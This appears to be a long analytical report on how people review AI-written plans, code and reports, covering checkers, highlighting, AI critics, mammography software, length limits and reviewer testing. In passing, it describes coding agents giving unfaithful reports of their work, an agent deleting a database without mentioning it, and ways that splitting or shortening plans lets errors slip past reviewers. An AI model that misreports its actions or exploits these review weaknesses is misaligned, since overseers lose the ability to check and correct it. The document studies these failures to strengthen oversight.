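Under the earlier model of reading time, a manager who spends ten minutes reading random passages of a 20,000-word plan catches under 1% of errors that depend on two separate passages. Even a list that included only one in fifty of the plan's dangerous assumptions would do better. But the manager could read all of a 1,000-word plan and catch 80% of these errors, and a list would have to be complete to match that. A list is therefore most useful when the reviewer can't finish the full text.

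A company could make the list more reliable by writing some requirements itself, such as "no deletion before a tested backup", and applying them to every migration. The list would then include them even if the agent would have missed them. Someone would still have to check each status, because an agent that misread the dates could wrongly mark the backup requirement as met.

### Who should write the summary?

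An AI system can sometimes recognise mistakes in its own summary when asked a narrower question. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading models whether certain research questions had already been studied. Their ordinary answers often exaggerated how much the cited papers had covered. But when three of the models separately checked the papers behind 138 of these exaggerations, they rejected 120. They also accepted 230 of 245 correct claims.

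This problem may not disappear as models improve. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the research questions more accurately but were less likely to state their judgment plainly in an ordinary answer. Zyskind got much clearer answers by assembling each one from the model's separate checks. With GPT-6 Astra, the share of answers that plainly described an unstudied question as unstudied rose from 8% to 95%.

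These questions were about research papers, but the method could also work for an agent's plan. Asking "Does any step delete data before the backup has been tested?" would probably be more useful than asking for a summary.

Presenting a check as the work of a different AI system doesn't make it independent. In the news article experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people who read explanations that supposedly came from a different AI missed most of the errors. They also rated their trust in the AI behind the answers at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 for people who had the whole article. However, those explanations were meant to justify the answers rather than check them.

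Yang and colleagues had a second system look for mismatches between an agent's report and the record of its work. When they asked GPT-6 Astra only to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they also gave it a guide to the common kinds of unfaithful claim and had it compare each claim with the record, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

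This checker can only test claims that are in the report. If the agent deletes a database and doesn't mention it, there is no claim to check. The study also didn't test whether people catch more errors when they see the checker's alarms.

A summary written from the action log could include the unreported deletion because it wouldn't depend on what the agent had planned or reported, but only if the log records what actually happened. Magentic-UI's record included the agent's own descriptions, and a summary based on those would still have listed three items in the shopping cart. None of these studies compared reviewers given a summary of the log with reviewers given the agent's self-report.

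### Links from a summary to its evidence

Links from a summary to its source let reviewers check the summary without searching the whole text. In Kambhamettu, Flores and Head's *Traceable Text* (2024), 20 people answered questions about medical notes using AI summaries. When they pointed at a phrase in the summary, the tool highlighted the matching passage in the notes.

Some of the summaries contained real errors by GPT-4. On questions about those errors, people gave the right answer 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Unlike the new interface for Magentic-UI, the links improved people's answers while leaving their confidence about the same.

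The notes were typically about 300 words long, and the questions directed people to the errors. A manager reviewing a forty-page plan gets no such questions. Medical experts checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off and 12 wrong.

Links also help only if people use them. According to *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT pointed at its references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, and no other chatbot had higher rates. People may use sources more when their task is to check a claim. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants said they used the source documents more than any other information, including the AI's verdict.

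Like a system that checks claims, links don't show what a summary leaves out, because an omitted passage has no link. Kambhamettu and colleagues partly addressed this by letting readers highlight every passage that the summary covered, so that the rest stood out as plain text. That could work well for a 300-word note. With a one-page summary of a forty-page plan, nearly everything would be plain text, so page 31 wouldn't stand out.

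## Does highlighting risky passages help?

Highlighting leaves the whole text in place and marks the parts that most need checking. People usually catch more of the errors that software marks, but they may look less closely at everything else. Highlighting may therefore not help overall if the software misses many errors.

### What software can mark

| Marked passage | How software finds it | What it tends to miss |
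|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Estimates how sure the AI model was of each word or claim | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Unsupported claim | Compares each claim with a source document | Mistakes in the source, and facts left out of the text |
| Irreversible action | Looks for deletions, payments, sent messages and similar steps | Harmful steps that aren't on the list |
| Departure from the request | Compares each step with what the user asked for | Anything the user forgot to ask for |

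A language model gives each possible next token (word fragment) a probability, so the simplest way to find where it had low confidence is to mark the tokens with low probabilities. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), software can also estimate confidence by comparing several answers to the same question, examining the model's internal activity, or having the model rate its own answer.

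A low probability doesn't always signal an error. When a model names a new variable in a program, many names would work, so each has a low probability. Models can also be confident in false claims. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that if a model repeats the same false claim in every answer, a method that looks for disagreement between answers won't mark it.

One method in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) looks for unsupported claims by giving an AI model a question, an answer and a reference passage, and asking it to mark the words in the answer that don't match the passage.

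Marks on irreversible actions show where an error would do the most damage, whether or not one is likely. In the migration plan, the AI system may have high confidence in the date for deleting the old database, and the date may match every source. A rule that marks all deletions would still lead the manager to the deletion on page 31. But unless the mark also pointed to page 12, the manager would need to think to check when the backup test takes place.

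### When highlighting breaks even

Suppose the marks cover a share *r* of the errors, and the reviewer catches a share *a* of the marked errors and *b* of the unmarked ones. Then

detection rate = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

If the reviewer would catch a share *u* without any marks, highlighting helps only when

*r* > (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose a reviewer catches 50% of errors without highlighting, but with it catches 90% of marked errors and 20% of unmarked ones. Highlighting then helps the reviewer catch more errors overall only if the marks cover more than 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the errors.

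| Share of errors marked | Marked errors caught (per 100 errors) | Unmarked errors caught (per 100 errors) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 12 | 48% |
| 60% | 54 | 8 | 62% |

False marks make highlighting less likely to help because they use up the reviewer's time. Suppose the reviewer has ten minutes and needs two for each mark. That is enough time to check five marks, so if there are ten, the reviewer catches about 45% of the marked errors instead of 90%. Even if the marks cover 60% of all errors, the detection rate falls to 35%, below the 50% the reviewer would have managed without highlighting. In this example, highlighting stops helping once there are more than six marks. False marks can also lead reviewers to reject sound work or, as happens with hospital alarms, to ignore the marks altogether.

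Highlighting can help while covering far fewer of the errors when the reviewer doesn't have time to read most of the text. Under the earlier model of reading time, a manager with ten minutes for a 20,000-word plan catches about 8% of errors. If the manager reads only the marked passages and catches 90% of the errors in them, the marks need to cover only 9% of all errors to match that rate.

### Code and search answers

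The choice of what to highlight matters a great deal. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct three short pieces of AI-written code, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens to which the AI model had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To predict those edits, the researchers first had nine other programmers fix the code, six per piece, and then highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed.

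| | No marks | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Marked tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed when nothing was marked | – | 23% | 47% |

Marks based on probability did not help. They often fell on correct code and missed some obvious errors. One participant said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Marks on likely edits made people faster than marks based on probability, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

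The marks on likely edits were also close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already fixed the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code, so it would probably do worse.

In one task, the marks on likely edits missed an error that occurs only in a rare case. If a programmer changed only the marked character, the code would pass every test but still contain that error. Three of the nine people with these marks made that mistake, compared with two of the eleven without marks. The groups are too small to show whether the marks made people less careful.

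Highlighting had a larger effect in an experiment from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), in which 120 people used an AI search tool to choose between pairs of cars. For the last pair, the tool's first answer often gave the wrong cargo space for one car. When the numbers had no colours, 26% of people chose the right car. This rose to 53% when low-confidence numbers were red, and to 58% when high-confidence numbers were also green.

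The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who first asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question about the last pair, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't.

However, the researchers made the wrong number appear in red and most other answers right. In terms of the formula, *r* was close to 1 and there were few false marks. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a good warning, but it doesn't show how they deal with unmarked errors or with a wrong number in green.

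Marks may also make people more suspicious of good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered difficult questions, then reconsidered their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4o. On questions from a law school admission test, marks on low-probability words made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People also followed right advice somewhat less often, though that drop could be chance. Overall, the marks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. A sentence reminding people to check the advice did improve it, but the study used only two questions from the admission test, so the result may not hold for others.

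### Ranked marks in long answers

A long text may contain so many marks that the reviewer has to choose which ones to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that ranks doubtful points in a long AI answer and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people used it on one answer. On another, they used a simpler tool that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to make five checks with each tool.

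| | Sentence labels | Ranked and explained marks |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on something that wasn't an error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgments | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |

The difference in correct judgments could be chance, but people made far fewer checks on false leads with the ranked marks. If they judged real errors as accurately as everything else, they correctly identified about 3.5 errors per answer with the ranked marks and 2.0 with the labels, or about nine and four an hour. The experiment shows that some marks are better than others, but it had no version without marks, so it doesn't show whether marks are better than ordinary reading.

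The study also didn't measure how many unmarked errors people missed. One participant said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". Another said that, when not in a hurry, they would spend extra time checking whether the tool had missed anything. Highlighting could therefore lengthen review for some people, even if it saves time for others.

*SpanUQ* warns that readers may also assume that someone has checked unmarked text. A confidence label can have the same effect. In interviews for Warren, Eser and colleagues' *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one person took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified". Others thought a percentage described how much of the answer was accurate, or how much of it came from the source. In the same paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had only small effects on how people judged an answer, and these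 effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

People may like highlighting for reasons largely unrelated to finding errors. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), colouring every phrase by its estimated accuracy made people trust the AI more and find its answers easier to check. The researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the colours might help less with a real system's mistakes.

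More accurate highlights may not be enough either. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 professional editors correcting machine translations and found only modest differences between highlights made by people and those made by software. The type of text, the language and the editor's working speed affected how well highlighting worked.

### AI critics

An AI critic reads an output and writes comments on possible faults. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers did some reviews alone and started others with either a review by GPT-4 or a complete list of the planted issues, which they believed was written by an AI.

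| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues already in the AI review | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's comments gave developers a large head start, but they found no more of the planted issues than they did without them. They didn't save time either, because they had to read and check the comments. The differences in time could be due to chance.

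These figures suggest that developers found only about 14% to 22% of the planted issues GPT-4 missed, assuming they kept 89% to 100% of those it identified. That is close to the 20% in the example above, where marks that cover about 43% of errors make no difference. The estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median. The issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

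Other evidence also suggests that GPT-4's review narrowed developers' attention. Across all their reviews, developers working alone commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started with GPT-4's review commented on 371. An organisation that gives several reviewers the same AI review may therefore lose some of the benefit of having several reviewers.

GPT-4 also drew attention to less important issues. On a scale from 1 to 3, two experienced developers gave the planted issues an average severity of 2.2 and the additional issues GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6. Yet GPT-4 missed a serious bug that made the program convert numbers to the wrong base. Most of the planted issues were about maintainability, so many of them wouldn't have been good reasons to reject the code.

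Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after people have finished their own. If a developer finds 50% of issues alone, and then accepts 90% of the 42% that the AI finds, the combined detection rate would be

1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.42) ≈ 69%.

This assumes that people and AI miss issues independently. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same ones. The extra step would also take time.

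Current critics are much better than GPT-4 was. Yang and colleagues' checker, which used GPT-6 Astra, found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports. A reviewer who catches 90% of such claims when they are marked and 20% when they aren't would catch 81% overall with this checker, though it can't mark omissions.

Newer AI critics may still point reviewers to the wrong places. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest models drew most of their criticisms of scientific papers from the appendix, which earlier models hadn't done. Some of those criticisms may be correct, but a reviewer with ten minutes might spend all of it on minor points. Evaluations should therefore measure coverage of the errors that ought to change the decision.

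Having critics show evidence instead of giving a verdict may also help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested AI assistance for people checking facts in AI outputs. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

### Two decades of marks on mammograms

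Breast cancer screening has the longest record of testing computer marks. In an early study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), 19 radiologists read mammograms that included 31 from women who had received a clear result but developed cancer within two years. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of readings without computer marks and 42% with them. They read the images without marks first, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

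The results in everyday screening were disappointing. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that US clinics did about 20% more biopsies after introducing the software, without clearly finding more cancers. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that radiologists detected 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it. Clinics chose whether to use the software, so neither study was as reliable as a randomised trial.

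A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women had much better results with modern AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common, though this could be chance. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%.

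*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each examination a risk score as well as marking suspicious areas. One radiologist read each examination with a low or medium score, and two read each one with a high score. If 10% of examinations have a high score, for example, radiologists do 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

The AI in the trial was more accurate than in the early studies, and it now influenced how many people read each image as well as where they looked. The trial is good evidence for the whole system, but it tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the marks contributed.

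The AI may also flag a smaller share of the cancers that people miss than of those they find. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its highest risk score to 93% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but to only 40% of those diagnosed between screenings, some of which may not have been visible on the images. A mark helps most when the reviewer would otherwise have missed the error, so the share of all errors a tool marks can make it look more useful than it is.

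The same system gave its highest score to about 9% of examinations without cancer. Among 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer, it would mark about 6 of the 8 and about 90 of the others. That many false marks can be acceptable in screening when each one leads only to a second reading.

Some screening programmes use AI without influencing radiologists' first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. A case that neither radiologist had selected still went to a joint discussion if the AI's score was high enough. This worked better than two radiologists alone, and the AI couldn't make them neglect unmarked areas during their first reading.

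### Why reports are harder to mark than images

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without cancer. The task is the same each time, and biopsies and later diagnoses usually reveal which images contained a tumour, so developers have many known cases for training the software and setting its threshold. AI-written plans differ much more from one another, and a company may never learn which ones contained errors.

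A tumour also appears in a specific place on an image, where it can be marked, but an error in a plan may depend on two dates nineteen pages apart, or on a missing step, for which there is no text to highlight.

Sorting whole outputs by risk may transfer better than marking passages. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 minutes for 100 plans of 8,000 words each. Under the earlier model of reading time, ten minutes per plan gives a detection rate of about 18%. If software picks out the 20 riskiest plans, the reviewer could spend 30 minutes on each of those and 5 on each of the others. The detection rate would be about 42% for the risky plans and 9% for the rest.

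If 60% of the faulty plans are among the 20 risky ones, the reviewer catches 29% of them in the same total time. But if the risky group contains fewer than about 25% of the faulty plans, the reviewer catches more of them by giving every plan ten minutes.

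## Do limits on length help?

Reviewers find a larger share of the defects in small code changes than in large ones, and people decide faster when they get a shorter document. It is much less clear that a limit on length makes people catch more errors, and no experiments seem to have tested such a limit on AI-written plans or reports.

A limit can shrink either the work or the description of the work. If a company limits how much code an agent may change at once, each change does less. If it limits how many words the agent may use to describe a sixty-step migration plan, the agent will still carry out all sixty steps, including any it left out of the description.

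### Small code changes

Software companies have limited the size of code changes for years. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for its developers, treats 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large. Reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. The guide offers practical advice but no data.

The best-known data come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. SmartBear, which sold the review software they used, analysed the 2,500 reviews in 2006. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's summary on AgileConnection, recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, with an absolute maximum of 400, because reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines in larger changes.

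That measure isn't a detection rate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Finding few defects per 1,000 lines could mean careless reviewers or good code. The same problem arose when SmartBear found hardly any defects in reviews where the author had added explanatory notes beforehand. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that authors had fixed their mistakes while writing the notes. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley suspected instead that the notes made reviewers less inclined to disagree.

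Conley also points out that reviewers found defects at about the same hourly rate whatever the size of the change. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour and spends 40 minutes on every change, and so finds 10 defects in each. That is 50 defects per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change but only 10 per 1,000 in a 1,000-line change, even though the reviewer worked equally well on both. If this explains the Cisco result, smaller changes help only when reviewers spend more time on each line.

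An experiment with known defects gives better evidence. In *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, Baum and colleagues (2019) had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small code change and two large ones, taking as long as they liked.

| | Small change | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 233 and 490 |
| Defects | 3 | 10 and 9 |
| Average time | 8.5 minutes | 27 and 24 minutes |
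| Time per line | 16 seconds | 7 and 3 seconds |
| Share of defects found | 59% | 35% |
| Defects found per hour | 15.7 | 9.5 |

The defects in the small change may have been easier to find, so the researchers also compared one type of defect that appeared in both the small change and the longest one, where two values were passed to a function in the wrong order. Developers found it 76% of the time in the small change. When the longest change was their first large review, they found one such defect in it 36% of the time.

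The small change always came first, but tiredness probably doesn't explain the gap, since developers found the same defect about as often in their second large review as in their first. A bigger weakness is that the small change was a different piece of code, not a shorter version of a large one. It also had more defects per line, which makes it easier to find many of them in an hour. The time per line suggests that developers didn't give the large changes enough extra time, even though nobody was hurrying them.

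Another 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews. Volunteers can quit, but an employee who has to give an answer might click "approve" instead.

Splitting a change that is already small seems to do little to help reviewers find defects. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of code, containing three planted defects, as either one change or two separate changes.

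| | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

The difference in defects found could easily be due to chance. The drop in false alarms was statistically significant, though it is based on seven comments. Splitting made no difference to how well people understood the purpose of the changes. The total amount of code stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when reviewers have less to read.

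An error's position can affect whether reviewers find it, even in a fairly short change. In an experiment reported in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed five files with at most 315 lines in total. The odds of finding one planted defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For example, if half the developers would find it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. The position of a second planted defect made no difference. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so putting the riskiest file first could help without shortening the change.

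### Does the same hold for AI-written code?

Data from 2025 and 2026 show that large AI-written changes are harder to handle, but they don't measure how well reviewers detect problems. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes lower merge rates for larger changes, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) links such changes to a greater burden on reviewers.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of merging a human-written change by 2.7%, but lowered the odds for an agent-written change by 2.8%. The researchers suggest that long discussions of agents' code may reflect how much needs correcting, and they recommend giving agents smaller tasks.

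These findings are all correlations. Large changes may do riskier things, and projects reject changes for many reasons besides errors. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected changes were clear failures by the agent. A lower merge rate for large changes is therefore weak evidence that reviewers find the defects in them.

### Shorter documents and better decisions

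Experiments with investors distinguish more clearly between the speed and quality of a decision. US investment funds used to send investors a prospectus that could be hundreds of pages long. In 2009, regulators began letting them send a summary of two to four pages instead. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) tested the summaries on 186 Harvard employees, who each divided two imaginary $100,000 portfolios among real funds. Their pay depended on how one of the portfolios performed.

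People who got the summaries took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 31.2 minutes for those with full prospectuses. Their choices were no better. The two groups chose funds with similar fees and past returns, and were about equally confident.

One group of participants had an investment period of only a month, so a fund with a high sales charge would have had to outperform a cheap one by an implausible margin to make up for the charge. Yet these participants chose funds with average charges of 3%, two percentage points more than necessary, and the summary didn't help. The charges were in the summary, so a lack of reading time can't be the whole explanation. Many people probably didn't understand how the charges worked.

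The summaries still cut the time by 28%. A reviewer who caught the same errors in 28% less time would catch 39% more per hour, an improvement if they spent the saved time reviewing something else. But the experiment measured investment choices and had no planted errors, so it can't show whether shorter documents make errors easier to miss.

It does suggest two risks. A reviewer who gets a short version may never open the long one, as very few of the participants who could ask for the full prospectus did so. Shortening a document can also introduce errors that weren't in the original. The researchers made mistakes in the summaries they prepared for two funds and had to discard the data from 125 other people.

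In 2016, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton similarly found that simplifying privacy notices had little or no effect on what people understood or how much personal information they were willing to share.

Some laws set a fixed limit. The EU's 2014 regulation on packaged investment products restricted the key information document for small investors to three sides of A4. It also required readable type, so that companies couldn't meet the limit by shrinking the letters. But a short document can still mislead. In January 2018, the month these documents became compulsory, the UK's financial regulator warned that their performance forecasts might look too optimistic in some cases.

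### How writers get around a limit

The simplest way to meet a length limit is to leave something out, as the fluent summary of the migration plan left out the order of events. Training AI models to write less also risks making them omit details the reviewer needs. An agent may do this without trying to hide anything, because a detail that would worry the reviewer may look minor to an agent that has overlooked the problem.

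Another way to meet a limit is to pack more into each sentence. "Drop legacy DB T+2, restore test T+4" is much shorter than an explanation that the company will delete the old database two days before it tests the backup. But a manager who doesn't know the abbreviations may take longer to understand the short version, and halving the number of words saves no time if the manager then reads at half the speed.

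Writers can also meet a limit by moving material into an appendix. The reviewer then has just as much to read or, more likely, leaves the appendix unread. Some conferences prevent this. The *Submission Guidelines* for SPAA, a conference on parallel computing, limit short papers to three pages, including the bibliography, and allow no appendix.

A ban like that would be too strict for many AI-written plans, because a reviewer may need the supporting evidence to check a doubtful step. A company could allow appendices for evidence but require every deletion, payment or other irreversible step to appear in the main text.

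### Splitting an 8,000-word plan

An agent could also meet a 1,000-word limit by splitting an 8,000-word plan into eight parts. Each part looks manageable, but the manager still has to read 8,000 words, which takes 40 minutes at 200 words a minute.

The table uses the earlier model, in which the plan has one error and a reviewer who reads the error recognises it 80% of the time. In the second row, the manager spends 75 seconds on each part.

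| Arrangement | Total time | Approvals | Detection rate, reading from the start | Detection rate, random scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 10 minutes | 1 | 20% | 18% |
| Eight parts | 10 minutes | 8 | 20% | 18% |
| Whole plan | 40 minutes | 1 | 80% | 51% |
| Eight parts | 40 minutes | 8 | 80% | 51% |

In this model, the whole difference comes from the extra time, not from splitting the plan. Splitting could still help in practice if the company sets aside five minutes for each of the eight parts, because it would then have to recognize that the whole plan needs 40. It could also do harm if the manager reads the first two parts carefully, runs out of time and approves the other six unread.

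Errors that depend on two passages become a particular problem, because the passages fall into different parts about seven times out of eight if each is equally likely to be anywhere in the plan. The manager then has to remember a date from one approval to the next. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, developers with better working memory tended to find more of the defects that required combining two places in the code, though the link was modest and they were no better at finding other defects.

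The order of the approvals can make this worse. If the agent carries out each part as soon as the manager approves it, the agent may delete the old database in part three before the manager reads in part six that nobody has tested the backup.

Splitting each plan into eight parts also means that a smaller share of the items the manager reviews contain errors. If one plan in ten contains a single error, only one part in 80 does, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Giving eight approvals per plan could also cause approval fatigue.

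Google's guide deals with some of these problems by defining a small change as one self-contained change, which should include its own tests. Developers can still separate a new feature from general tidying of the code. By the same rule, the migration plan should keep the backup, its test and the deletion in one part, even if that part exceeds 1,000 words. The payment schedule could go in another.

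### Limits on the number of outputs

How much a reviewer has to read also depends on how many outputs arrive. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited each author to five submissions for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules.

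STOC's limit of five papers per researcher didn't prevent a large increase in submissions. Its public list shows 1,665, about twice as many as before. There might have been more without the limit, but most researchers probably wouldn't have submitted more than five papers anyway. The programme committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions. In practice, outside reviewers share the work.

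A limit on papers per author doesn't limit the number of authors. ICLR, an AI conference, limits each author to 20 papers for 2027, and people who have never published at a major conference in the field to one. According to STOC's organisers, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before.

For the same reason, if several teams at a company each have an AI agent that reports to the same manager, the company should limit the manager's total reading time, not the number of reports each agent can send.

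STOC's other new requirement makes submitting a paper more work for the author. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which an author explains the main ideas. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Someone with five papers must record at least 100 minutes.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take at least 555 hours for all 1,665 papers. But they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That saves time, but reviewers could reject correct papers because their authors explain them badly. The video mainly tests whether the author understands the work, and an author who understands a proof can still have made a mistake in it. STOC's *Call for Papers* sets the decision date as 1 February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rules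 work.

A company could borrow the idea by asking the employee who requested a plan to explain its riskiest steps in five minutes before the manager reviews it. The employee would have to read the plan first and might catch some errors before they reach the manager.

### Letting software check the steps

Mathematicians can sometimes shorten a review without leaving anything unchecked. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A reader who trusts the software doesn't have to read the steps, even if they fill hundreds of pages.

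The reader still has to check that the theorem matches its author's claim by reading the statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem about the difference between two quantities could therefore be correct in Lean but mean something other than the reader expects. And if a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them.

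This differs from a summary because the software has checked the part the reader skips. A manager who reads a summary of a migration plan has to trust that the pages it leaves out contain no problems.

Some properties of a plan are simple enough to check in the same way. A company could require every deletion to come after a backup test, and have software compare the dates in all sixty steps. The manager would then need to read one rule instead of searching 8,000 words for two dates. But the rule has to be right, because one that only requires a test to come first would accept a plan that deletes the database even if the test fails.

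Machine checking is also possible for code, and it can cover every possible input, while ordinary tests try only some. But it checks the code only against the written requirements. In the earlier programming experiment, one function ignored refunds. Software could prove that this function adds up charges correctly, but the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake unless someone had included refunds in the requirements. Many questions about a plan, such as whether the new supplier is reliable, are also hard to put into a form that software can check.

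### When a limit should raise detection

Suppose a company limits plans to 2,000 words, the most a manager can read in ten minutes. Without the limit, the manager reads the first 2,000 words of an 8,000-word plan, or a quarter of it. If errors are spread evenly through the long plan and are just as easy to recognise in the short version, the limit helps the manager catch more of them only if more than a quarter are still visible in the short version.

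Cutting words at random would leave about a quarter of the errors visible, so the limit helps only if the writer is better than chance at keeping the passages that matter. That should be easy if much of the plan is padding, but it is harder if the plan is only slightly too long. The manager would have read 80% of a 2,500-word plan anyway, so the short version has to show more than 80% of the errors to help. If the manager can already read the whole plan, a limit can save time but is more likely to hide an error than reveal one, unless the extra words were distracting. In the small experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people spotted fewer wrong answers among the shortest answers than among those of medium length.

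For the limit to help, the manager also has to keep the time it saves. If the company responds by sending four 2,000-word plans to review in the same ten minutes, the manager is back to reading a quarter of the text.

Where possible, limiting the work in each plan is safer than limiting the plan's description. An agent could move 500 customer records first and wait for the manager to check the result before it proposes the next step. The first plan would be shorter because it covers less work, and a mistake would affect fewer customers. Some tasks are harder to divide, and the company may still have to delete the old database all at once. The manager probably needs an exception to the word limit for that step and enough time to read the longer plan.

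## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers still catch errors?

The most direct test is to put known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers catch. Approval rates, signatures and reviewers' confidence are easier to collect, but all three can look good even when reviewers miss most errors.

A high approval rate may only mean that the AI system makes few errors, and a signature doesn't show that anyone read the output. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide, because people checking coding and browsing agents were often as confident about the errors they missed as about those they caught.

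Experience doesn't guarantee good reviews either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 20% when they were wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

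### A failing AI that few doctors noticed

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI system stops working properly. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but during the study its recommendations were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

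The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% for the first ten sounds to 58% for the last ten. Every recommendation in the last ten was wrong, so the doctors caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

After the experiment, only six participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, the number rose to 18. The last ten sounds included an extra clue because the picture on the screen showed a different recording from the one playing.

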